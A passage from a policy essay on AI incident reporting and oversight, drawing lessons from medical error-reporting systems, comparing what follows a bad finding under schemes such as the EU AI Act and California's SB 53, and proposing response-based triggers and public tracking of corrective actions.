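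Several features seem to distinguish the reports that led to change. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting systems were more likely to improve safety when they had clear definitions, as in blood transfusion and drug reporting. Three American programmes that collected reports of errors with the blood thinner heparin used different categories, which made their data difficult to combine. More than half of the 35 studies mentioned the need for less punishment, or for anonymity and freedom from blame. Reports were also more effective as part of a wider safety programme than alone.

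They found that reporting worked best when clinical teams owned it and worst when a distant department did. Central monitoring can also work, as it did for the drug reports sent to national regulators. Both findings make sense if reports should go to whoever can recognize the problem and fix it. Ward staff can notice that their syringe pumps are confusing and replace them, but a drug that damages the liver of one patient in 20,000 is too rare a problem for them to detect, and they couldn't change the drug anyway.

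Some AI problems are confined to one organisation, while others affect every product built on the same model. If an employer sets the pass mark in its CV-screening tool too high, the employer or its regulator can correct it. But a model that marks down foreign qualifications in every product built on it needs a body that can see all those products and reach the developer. This supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's combination of sector regulators and a central body more than it supports either alone.

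The difference between strong and weak actions also applies here. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet restrictions and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua. A test environment with no route to the internet works even if nobody is paying attention, while monitoring helps only if a person or another program responds to the alerts. A government would therefore learn more by asking developers what kind of correction they made after each incident than by asking only whether they made one.

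### What AI schemes say should happen next

Stein and colleagues use "interconnected" in their title to mean linking different kinds of data, and also linking the data to specific measures that reduce a risk. The aim is for a pattern in incidents and usage to lead to a new safeguard or a change in how a company offers its model. Existing schemes vary widely in how far they link data to such measures.

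| Scheme | What follows a bad finding | Who makes sure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing | AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report or breaks its own framework, but no required correction | Attorney general |
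| Federal practices of October 2026 | The developer finds the root cause and strengthens its controls before restarting | Nobody, because they are voluntary |
| White House Accord | A board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | The company's own board |
| British testing agreements | No legal consequence, though developers have strengthened safeguards after tests | The institute, if the company lets it test again |
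| US early-access framework | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The EU has the clearest path from a finding to a decision, but it hasn't yet used the last step. California's law rewards vague promises, because a developer that breaks a promise in its own framework can face a penalty, while one that promised less and had the same accident may not.

Schemes for monitoring AI's effects on society are further from tying data to decisions. Stein and colleagues would have officials analyse each data point and then decide what to ask next, which is sensible research but doesn't commit anyone to act. None of the proposals for tracking jobs specifies what a government would do if employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by another 10%. Stanford HAI expects incident reports to help policymakers fill gaps in regulation only where gaps exist, and policymakers would still choose whether to fill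 them.

Governments sometimes tie a decision to a statistic in advance. American states must pay up to 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefit when the share of insured workers claiming it averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Nobody has to show why unemployment rose. A government could set a similar trigger for retraining money in occupations where hiring of young people collapses, without waiting for economists to agree on how much of the fall AI caused.

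Triggers based on developers' incident counts would be riskier, because a penalty that starts at the tenth incident gives a company a reason to stop looking for incidents after the ninth. Triggers based on how developers respond would be safer. For example, a developer that hadn't corrected a serious fault within 60 days would have to explain why to the regulator, however many faults it had found.

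For findings that don't fit a formula, a government could adopt the 90-day reply. A developer or minister who received a serious finding would have to say by a fixed date what they would do about it. The NTSB tracks its recommendations publicly and records whether it considers each response acceptable. A body that monitors AI could likewise publish when it sent each finding, who had to answer, what they changed and whether the problem came back, without revealing how an attack worked.
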